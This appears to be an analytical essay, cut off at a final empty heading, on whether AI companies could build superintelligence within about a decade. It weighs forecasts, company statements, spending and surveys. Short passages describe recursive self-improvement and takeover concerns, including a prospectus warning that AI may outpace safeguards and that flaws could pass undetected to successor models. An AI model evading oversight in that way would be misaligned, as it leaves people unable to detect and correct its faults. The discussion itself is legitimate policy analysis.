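# Whether companies could build superintelligence within years, and the case for policy now

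## What the claim says and how to test it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as an intellect that far outperforms humans in "virtually all domains of interest". As of November 2026, no such system existed. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build one, and they are committing money and staff on schedules of years rather than decades. If they could succeed within the period over which companies ordinarily plan and finance projects, governments would have reason to make policy for the consequences now. People who argue about this use "AGI", "years away" and "speculative" loosely, and some of their disagreement is only about the words.

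### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of superintelligence is older than the AI industry. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and later writers have built growth models of this feedback loop. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records that Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that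 he expected thinking machines to soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control.

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His error is a good reason to be cautious about predicted dates, though it doesn't affect the definition or the feedback argument.

Both definitions compare a system with people across all or virtually all intellectual work, so a program that beats every human at chess falls far short of both. Neither definition includes a test. Glenn Lockwood, a computing engineer who keeps public notes on the subject, compares superintelligence to the Turing test because it is easy to define but hard to assess concretely. Forecasters have therefore looked for nearer milestones that people could recognise when they are reached.

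### AGI and the milestones between

The most familiar of these is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Definitions vary considerably, so a predicted date for AGI means very little without one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AGI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It also cites writers who hold that AGI has already arrived. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called AGI "not a super useful term" in 2025, according to statements Lockwood has collected. In August 2026 he said that his company would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

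The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a more exact ladder:

- **Automated coder.** Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place this roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
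- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** This is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treats it as the meaning of AGI.
- **Superintelligence.** In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) this means an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The definitions of the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher depend on a choice that a company would make, which is an improvement on "as clever as a person". But no company is likely to fire its engineers to run the test, so forecasters need a substitute measure. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds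 to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

A forecast date for one milestone cannot be used as the date for another, even when both come from the same people. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that in January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their date for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034. A reader who saw "early 2030s" in one article and "2034" in another might mistake them for competing forecasts of the same milestone.

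Adding a standard gap also fails to convert a forecast date for one milestone into a date for another, because forecasters disagree about how long the gap is. In the LessWrong comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader expected the automated coder sooner than Eli Lifland does but top-expert-dominating AI later, so which of them has the "shorter timeline" depends on the milestone.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all judged that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their January forecast of 2034 was for superintelligence, so comparing the two dates would overstate how far their views had moved. Some of the seven-year difference is the time they expect between automating AI research and reaching superintelligence. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A government can therefore use it directly to see what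 would happen if it did nothing, but a bettor who expects governments to act would have to adjust it first.

### What "within years" means

"Business timescale" here means the period over which companies plan, finance and recover investments, which is about three to ten years. The term has no settled definition in finance or AI research. Corporate plans commonly look three to five years ahead. Large cloud companies have tended to spread the cost of servers over five or six years, although data-centre buildings last much longer. A venture capital fund typically runs for about ten years before it returns its investors' money. Many firms depart from these rules of thumb.

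Counted from December 2026, the period ends in late 2029 on a strict reading and in late 2036 on a loose one. January's date of 2034 for superintelligence falls within the period only on the loose reading. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, which is too late on either reading. But even odds by 2047 are compatible with a meaningful chance before 2036.

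A company can recover the cost of a data centre by selling products that fall well short of superintelligence. Its ten-year investment is therefore evidence that it expects customers, but only indirect evidence of what it expects to have invented by then. The investment alone doesn't show when superintelligence will arrive.

### Three meanings of "speculative"

Critics often dismiss the whole subject as speculative. HotNews.ro reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. Calling the subject speculative can mean at least three things, and evidence that would refute one may not refute another.

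The claim may mean that nobody is trying to build superintelligence. A single organisation with that stated aim, the staff and the money is enough to refute this. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then continue the research. He writes that this remained a theoretical idea for over half a century after Good. By November 2026 he could name four start-ups, including Recursive, whose website announces "safe, self-improving superintelligence", and he found that the major AI companies were thinking about the subject a lot.

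The claim may mean that no evidence bears on the question. An observation that should change a reasonable person's estimate, up or down, would refute it. Conitzer ran a small test. As an ordinary user, he asked a commercial AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, without explaining how. It did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several. The resulting model was poor. He concludes that the AI can carry out many of the necessary steps automatically, but that this does not show it can produce radically new ideas. He also thinks the direct evidence for recursive self-improvement is much weaker than the evidence that AI endangers cybersecurity. His test is weak evidence, but it bears on the question, since failure at the first step would also have been informative.

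The third meaning, and the one worth arguing over, is that the probability is negligible. Effort alone cannot refute this, since alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold without improving their odds. Refuting it takes a well-supported estimate above some threshold, so anyone who uses the word should say what the threshold is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates the likelihood of a harmful event from its severity and warns that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic. The threshold depends on severity, since a one per cent chance is negligible for rain but not for a reactor meltdown.

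The best way to defend the third meaning is to name a barrier that is likely to last ten years. The Carnegie Endowment listed some candidates in September 2023: progress needed new technical breakthroughs, developers might run out of high-quality online text, and the rising cost of training would be hard to sustain. Later events can support or contradict each of these claims, so the list is more useful than the word "speculative".

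### The argument, premise by premise

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), was the fullest early statement of the policy argument by prominent researchers. *Science* published it in May 2024. Its 25 authors included the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They said that they did not know how AI would unfold, but that "we must take seriously" the possibility that generalist systems will outperform humans across many critical domains within the current decade or the next.

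That is a more modest claim than it may sound. "Many critical domains" is a lower bar than superintelligence, and "the next" decade runs to the end of the 2030s, some years past even the loose business timescale. The paper cannot settle whether companies will succeed by 2036. It does contain nearly every step of the case for acting early, which runs as follows:

1. Developers are trying to build superintelligence.
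2. They have large resources for the attempt.
3. Success within the business timescale has a non-negligible probability.
4. The consequences of success would be very large.
5. Preparing for those consequences takes years.
6. So governments should begin making policy now.

What company executives say, whom they hire and what they spend all bear on premises 1 and 2. Their statements are the weakest evidence because, as Conitzer points out, some of the companies are likely to sell shares to the public soon at very high valuations. Spending is harder to fake. Bengio and colleagues reported that investment in training the leading models was tripling each year and that technology companies had the cash to scale up their latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If that factor refers to spending, tripling each year would reach the hundredfold limit in a little over four years and the thousandfold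 limit in a little over six. The money would then last for much of the business timescale but not obviously for all of it, which leaves some room for the Carnegie Endowment's doubt about cost.

The first two premises matter mainly because they support the third. The probability of success would be close to zero without effort or money, though it could still be small with both. Five kinds of evidence bear on premise 3 more directly: expert surveys and prediction markets, measured trends in capability, mathematical models, measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research, and scenario forecasts. Bengio and colleagues relied on trends. Besides the growth in spending, they estimated that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips improves by a factor of 1.4 each year and the efficiency of training algorithms by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the three rates gives roughly a tenfold yearly increase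 in effective computing power, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They also saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. The calculation doesn't show how many tenfold increases separate current systems from superintelligence.

According to HotNews.ro, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said many people lengthened their forecasts during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI performance is. This unevenness counts against premise 3. He also said enormous inertia in the real world would delay complete social change. That counts against premise 4, because a company could have a superintelligent system in its data centre well before hospitals or ministries worked any differently.

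The evidence for premise 4 is mostly reasoning and opinion, with some support from incidents and tests involving existing systems. Bostrom's essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which predates his book of the same name, gives the basic argument that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth, so a large change in who is most intelligent would change a great deal else. In a 2023 survey of researchers, cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. These figures are judgments, and there are no past superintelligences to check them against.

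People inside the industry also disagree. According to a 2026 Anthropic essay that Conitzer quotes, bottlenecks would still set the pace of change for most people, because more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner. Premise 4 does not require catastrophe, however. Bengio and colleagues expected immense benefits from well-managed AI, including cures for diseases, and large benefits also require decisions about who receives them.

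Premise 5 is based on how long laws, institutions and technical standards have taken to develop in the past. Bengio and colleagues pointed to climate change, which took decades to acknowledge and confront. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion would force decisions far faster than human institutions are built to make them. The premise also determines which forecast matters. If preparation takes five years, a government starting in December 2026 needs to know the probability that superintelligence will arrive before the end of 2031. That probability could be too high to ignore even if the median date, which most headlines report, is 2040.

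Measurements can confirm the premises but not the conclusion, which also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that early measures would do more good than harm. Bengio and colleagues asserted that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon, but whether that holds depends on the measures. Theirs included requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches stated capabilities and relax if progress slows. "Now" also needs a date. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, Miles Brundage, in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, urged people who could improve AI governance to do it immediately or within the next few months. Those months have passed, so anyone who repeats the advice in December 2026 has to explain what a government can still usefully do and what harm another year of waiting would cause.

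## What the companies say, whom they hire and what they spend

What companies say and do is the main evidence for the first two premises, on effort and resources. The cost to a company varies widely, from nothing when its chief executive announces an aim to possible bankruptcy when it signs a ten-year contract for computing power.

### Stated aims

OpenAI's charter commits it to AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By June 2025 Altman was calling the company "before anything else" a superintelligence research company, as quoted in *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026). In October 2025 he gave target dates of September 2026 for an AI working at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, and said that OpenAI might fail completely. March 2028 is well within even the strict reading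 of the business timescale, but an automated AI researcher is a step short of superintelligence.

Meta and Microsoft both have teams with "superintelligence" in their names. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and wrote a month later that superintelligence was "now in sight". He meant a "personal superintelligence" that would help each user pursue their own goals. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, formed a superintelligence team in November 2025 to pursue what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable systems that stay under human control and often specialise in a field such as medicine. An AI that could only diagnose illness, but did so better than every doctor, might meet Suleyman's definition but would fall far short of Bostrom's.

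Anthropic and Google tend to use terms other than "superintelligence". Dario Amodei writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which countless highly intelligent models work together and finish weeks-long tasks without supervision. Kolt takes this as a description of superintelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that Google defines AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which is a lower bar. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said several times in 2025 that AGI was probably five to ten years away. Ten years is close to the end of the loose business timescale, and his estimate was for AGI rather than superintelligence.

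Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. He announced that the company would have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. But in November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI that can learn as a person does, and become superhuman as a result, might be five to twenty years away. So a company can be sincere about pursuing superintelligence even if it expects that this could take until after 2036.

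Chinese developers have similar ambitions. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, said in September 2025 that AGI was now certain and that artificial superintelligence was the eventual goal. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

All this shows that some companies are trying to build superintelligence. It is much poorer evidence of when any of them will succeed, because each company defines success for itself. Fletcher and Khan call these definitions "political instruments". According to leaked documents they cite, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI would have to generate $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. Microsoft stood to lose its rights to whatever OpenAI built after that point, so Fletcher and Khan suspect that the threshold rewarded delay and vagueness.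 OpenAI could also meet the threshold with a popular chatbot, or miss it despite building a superintelligence if it gave the system away.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a test that outsiders could in principle run. Employers try out an AI in a job without knowing it is an AI, then decide whether to hire it. Mann considers AI "transformative" once it can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. That level is still below superintelligence, but the test measures how well AI does a job rather than relying on the company's own accounts.

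### What they tell investors

The prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026 deserves more weight than an essay by the company's chief executive, because investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a US share prospectus. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by listed companies from such suits, but it does not cover IPOs, in which companies first sell shares to the public.

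Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic also warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" now that its models contribute to its own research. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a related warning that, with recursive self-improvement, a flaw in one model could pass to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate".

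The page count is weak evidence of how serious the risks are. Jay Ritter, an IPO specialist at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The law encourages this, because a company is harder to sue over a danger it has already disclosed. Anthropic also gives up little by naming a risk without giving its probability. The risk factors contain no forecast, but they show that Anthropic's lawyers thought an investor might one day complain about runaway AI, which would have been an unusual concern for securities lawyers in 2016.

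Anthropic's description of its business plan is better evidence, because a company takes a legal risk if it tells investors something it does not believe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the form on which a company registers its shares), the commentator thezvi concludes that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering. If he is right, Anthropic toned down its usual message about the risks for investors.

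Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a similar but shorter statement to investors. On its earnings call of 28 October 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai said he expected "continued acceleration because of RSI" (recursive self-improvement) over the next twelve months, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). His other remarks suggest he meant something modest. He had been describing how much Google's newest models helped its software engineers, and Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports him saying that some product teams shipped 35% more code. Helping engineers write code faster falls short of an AI designing its successor without them. The 1995 law gives a listed company more protection on an earnings call than Anthropic had in its prospectus.

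Even so, five years earlier the chief executive of a company that size would hardly have used the term with shareholders. Alphabet's shares fell 8.7% in after-hours trading according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), and more than 10% according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), which blamed weak profit, slower advertising growth and heavy spending on AI.

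### Hiring

Meta's 2025 recruitment drive produced the best-known figures for pay. In June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its superintelligence lab. Altman said the same month that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people received such offers. *The New York Times* later reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had accepted an offer of about $250 million over four years.

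Ordinary business reasons could explain sums like these, so they are not proof that Meta thinks superintelligence is close. Deitke's package works out at $62.5 million a year. Meta's capital expenditure in 2025, meaning its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was about $72 billion. A researcher who made that equipment 1% more productive would be worth around $720 million, even if Meta used it only to choose advertisements. High pay does suggest that Meta thinks a few people make a large difference to the quality of its models.

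Job moves are also evidence, though they point in several directions. Former OpenAI employees who doubted that the company would develop AI safely founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind modern language models. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and its first chief executive, left for Meta in 2025. He would have had good reason to stay if he had thought his own company was about to succeed, unless he believed that Meta would succeed first because it had far more chips.

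Some researchers have changed jobs to pursue alternatives to the leading approach. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, left in November 2025 to found a company because he doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. Others have founded companies based on the opposite view, including the four start-ups devoted to recursive self-improvement that Conitzer counted in 2026. Investors will fund both kinds, so a start-up's funding is weak evidence that its theory is correct.

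Meta has also cut staff, removing about 600 jobs from its superintelligence organisation in October 2025 but sparing the team with its newest recruits. By thezvi's figures, Anthropic has only about 5,300 employees and earned $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026. Both companies are relying on a small number of people with a great deal of computing power, so headcount is a poor measure of the scale of their effort.

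### What the spending would have to earn

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, and some later increased their plans. Alphabet raised its planned spending from around $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion. In October it kept that range and said it expected to spend significantly more in 2027.

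If the four companies write off $725 billion over five years, roughly as they do with servers, the charge against their profits is $145 billion a year. The 2025 spending adds $82 billion a year, bringing the annual charge for the two years of building to $227 billion.

The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who put OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $50 billion in October 2026, with a projection of $70 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Their combined revenue was running at roughly $117 billion a year, less than the write-off on the 2026 spending alone.

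The comparison is rough and has errors in both directions. Some of the $725 billion buys warehouses, ordinary web servers and long-lived buildings. The four companies also have other customers for their computing power and use some of it themselves. Google Cloud alone earned $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but adding that to the total would double-count the money that Anthropic collected from its customers and then paid to Google.

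However, running costs left Anthropic with only about $1.8 billion of its $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue, an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Bloomberg figures that thezvi cites. The owners of the data centres also want a return as well as their money back. To recover $725 billion over five years with an 8% annual return, they would need about $182 billion a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff.

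None of this requires superintelligence. About 150 million people paying $100 a month would bring in $182 billion a year. If running costs took half the revenue, it would take about 300 million subscribers to have that much left over. That is a lot of people at that price, but a very good assistant for office work might plausibly attract them.

If the companies keep spending $725 billion every year and write off each year's spending over five years, the annual charge would reach the full $725 billion by the fifth year. With running costs at half of revenue, they would then need 1.2 billion people paying $100 a month to cover their costs. Alphabet said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had a billion users, but using an app is very different from paying $1,200 a year for it. To earn that much, the companies would probably need AI that does a considerable share of the world's paid office work,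 which is a much more ambitious product than an assistant but still much less than a superintelligence.

The companies' spending is better evidence of their resources than of their chance of success, and even those resources have limits. IBTimes UK reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash. It raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the same quarter. Alphabet was in no financial danger, with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, but it was no longer paying for its data centres out of current income alone.

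Anthropic has committed itself more heavily relative to its size. According to its prospectus, it must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for computing power over the coming years, "regardless of actual usage". Estimates of the total depend on what they include. *The Wall Street Journal* puts the cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, while thezvi puts all the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

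Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports, quoting the prospectus, that the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year to a single supplier, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. A company would sign such a contract only if it expected its sales to keep growing very quickly, so Anthropic's managers can hardly expect AI to stall, though they need not expect superintelligence.

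Anthropic has cash to fall back on. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131 billion of it. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but about $72 billion of that came from accounting rules that treat a rise in the company's value as a cost on certain financing agreements. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the listing then raised more than $107 billion in total, including a private placement and some shares that the founders sold.

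Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of whether investors expect it to build a superintelligence. At the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion on its outstanding shares, or 19 times its run rate. That is expensive, but investors have paid similar multiples for fast-growing software companies that nobody expected to build a superintelligence. Prospective buyers had suggested valuations of up to $2 trillion in early October, then $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Investors' views about superintelligence are very unlikely to have changed that much in a month.

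Lenders were even more cautious, treating Anthropic as a promising company that might not be able to repay its debts. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi puts the yield on its junior debt at around 8.5%. Lenders confident that Anthropic would soon own the most valuable technology in history would have seen little risk of default and accepted a much lower rate.

### The interest-rate test

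Share prices reflect hopes for particular companies. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a broader test in *AGI and the EMH*, using real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what is publicly known.

Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save today, and someone who expects to be dead has no reason at all. If many people held either belief, they would lend less and borrow more until real rates rose. So expectations of transformative AI should push rates up whether people think it will go wonderfully or terribly. In its simplest form the relationship is:

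real interest rate ≈ time preference + (smoothing × expected growth)

Time preference is how much people discount the future merely because it comes later. Smoothing measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to being poor now and rich later. With time preference of 1%, smoothing of one and expected growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 1% + 1 × 2%, or 3%. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that AI will raise growth to 10%. Expected growth becomes 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%, and the real rate rises to 5.4%. Fear of extinction acts like higher time preference, and a 10% chance of it over ten years adds about one percentage point to the rate.

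This version exaggerates the effect on long-term bonds. A fixed payment in 2050 matters much less to someone who has become rich, so buyers value the bond mainly for the future in which growth stays at 2%. If growth immediately and permanently settled at either 2% or 10%, the same assumptions would give a yield of about 4.8% on a ten-year bond and 4.1% on a thirty-year one.

At the end of 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded a little under 2%, and thirty-year ones roughly 2.6%. Both yields are well below what a 30% chance of explosive growth implies, but they are also below the 3% that the formula gives without AI. Some investors accept low returns on US government debt because it is safe and easy to sell, and actual time preference may be lower than 1%. A formula that is off by a percentage point before AI is included cannot detect small effects.

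A non-negligible chance of explosive growth might well have only a small effect on bond yields. On the assumptions above, a 9% chance of 10% growth would add only about half a percentage point to the ten-year yield. Central banks and government deficits often move yields by more than that in a single year. The test is good evidence that bond investors in 2025 did not confidently expect explosive growth. It cannot show that they put the chance below one in ten, which matters a good deal for the third premise.

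Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided the problem of the starting point in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by examining how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had led investors to expect explosive growth sooner, long-term yields should have risen. They typically fell by economically large amounts and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to think extreme outcomes, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, were less likely.

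That result counts against the view that markets were already pricing in superintelligence. It is not decisive, because the number of releases was limited and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. Investors may also have expected more from a model than it delivered. The releases studied came before the systems of 2025 and 2026.

A rise in yields would not prove that superintelligence is near. Companies that borrow tens of billions of dollars for data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which can raise interest rates by itself. The test also measures what bond investors believe, and they could be wrong. They have good reason to be careful because their money is at stake, but few study AI research for a living, and a thirty-year bond is a slow way to profit from disagreeing with the market about what will happen by 2029.

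### The charge of hype

Critics say that the companies exaggerate to raise money. Warning that a product may become too powerful also advertises its power, and Conitzer's suspicion about firms preparing to list could apply to Anthropic. In June 2026, just as it was preparing to go public, Anthropic published an account of its progress towards recursive self-improvement and urged an industry-wide pause in AI development (Fortune, 2026).

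The critics have little else in common. Donald Trump called the companies' warnings "a hoax", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called their fears a "distraction", though he has interests of his own because Nvidia sells AI chips. Chinese state media attributed Anthropic's warnings to Chinese competition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Kolt lists among the sceptics, argue more carefully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

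The companies' everyday conduct seems to support the critics, since a company that expected to own a superintelligence within a few years would presumably not bother to sell advertising space. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Alphabet talks to investors mostly about Search, YouTube and cloud computing, and in July, Pichai (2026) led the *Q2 2026 earnings call* with 17% growth in Search revenue.

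A company close to building superintelligence would still have good reasons to sell advertisements. Training ever larger models is extremely expensive, and investors are more willing to fund it when they can see customers. A company that is unsure whether superintelligence will arrive in three years or thirty also needs a business in case it takes thirty, and a few hundred engineers working on advertisements cost very little compared with data centres. A company that was only pretending to be close would sell advertisements too, so selling them isn't evidence either way. The same is true of much of the spending, since one would expect $725 billion of data centres both from firms that believe superintelligence is coming and from firms that only want to sell cloud computing.

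Some of the companies' conduct is easier to explain if they believe what they say about AI progress. Anthropic's seven founders sold just over 23 million shares in the IPO, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, and kept a stake worth nearly $150 billion. Founders who knew the claims were false would have wanted to sell more, although underwriters usually limit how much founders can sell at a listing. Anthropic also has contracts for computing power that it must pay for even if it doesn't use it, which would be reckless if the company privately expected progress to stop. In 2026 the leading developers accepted real costs by pausing some training and shelving a release.

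Anthropic's call for a pause is weaker evidence. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. An industry-wide pause would harm Anthropic much less than stopping alone, and it could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead at the time.

The companies' conduct suggests that many of their leaders believe a good part of what they say. Their belief is some evidence that superintelligence is near, because they see unreleased models and internal results before anyone else does. But widespread agreement within the companies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people who already think superintelligence is near are more likely to found these companies, join them and stay.

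## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Most AI researchers do not work for the companies trying to build superintelligence, so they have less to gain from saying it is near. Pollsters have asked thousands of them about human-level AI, but far fewer about superintelligence. The answers range from "it already exists" to the twenty-second century, and much of the variation depends on who answers and how the pollster words the question.

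### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the longest series of expert surveys. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined the answers into a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, the latter being the figure Rendall and colleagues cite. Both estimates assume that nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime.

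AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents put the date for even odds at 2042. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, so the wait for even odds fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

Researchers have also moved their forecasts later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, some of whom had taken part in the 2016 round. Those returning participants moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, while new participants gave 2060 for a similar milestone. The 16-year gap between two groups surveyed in the same year makes the five-year move from 2047 to 2042 look small. The 12-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is harder to dismiss because ChatGPT came out in between.

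High-level machine intelligence differs from superintelligence, and either could come first. The definition of high-level machine intelligence covers every task, including bricklaying, so an AI could outthink everyone and still not meet it until cheap robots existed. An AI that was only slightly better than people at everything would meet the definition without being a superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Rendall and colleagues note that more than half of participants in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people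 at most tasks.

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online about superintelligence, which it defined as a system well beyond the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 5.9% thought it already existed. So at least a quarter thought it would exist by 2036, not counting anyone who expected it within five years. But even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. The 5.9% must also have used a loose definition or misread the question, since no such system existed.

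The most quoted sceptical result comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US-based scientific society, which surveyed 475 researchers, mostly academics, for a March 2025 report. About 76% thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) contrasted this with Altman's claim that AGI was "coming into view".

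The AAAI question was about a method and gave no date. Companies that pay researchers millions of dollars presumably hope for new methods as well as larger versions of the old ones. In the Cybernews survey, 54 of the 103 respondents said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 gave both answers. A researcher can therefore doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. The AAAI result counts against premise 3 only for those who also think the breakthroughs will come slowly.

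### One milestone, two wordings

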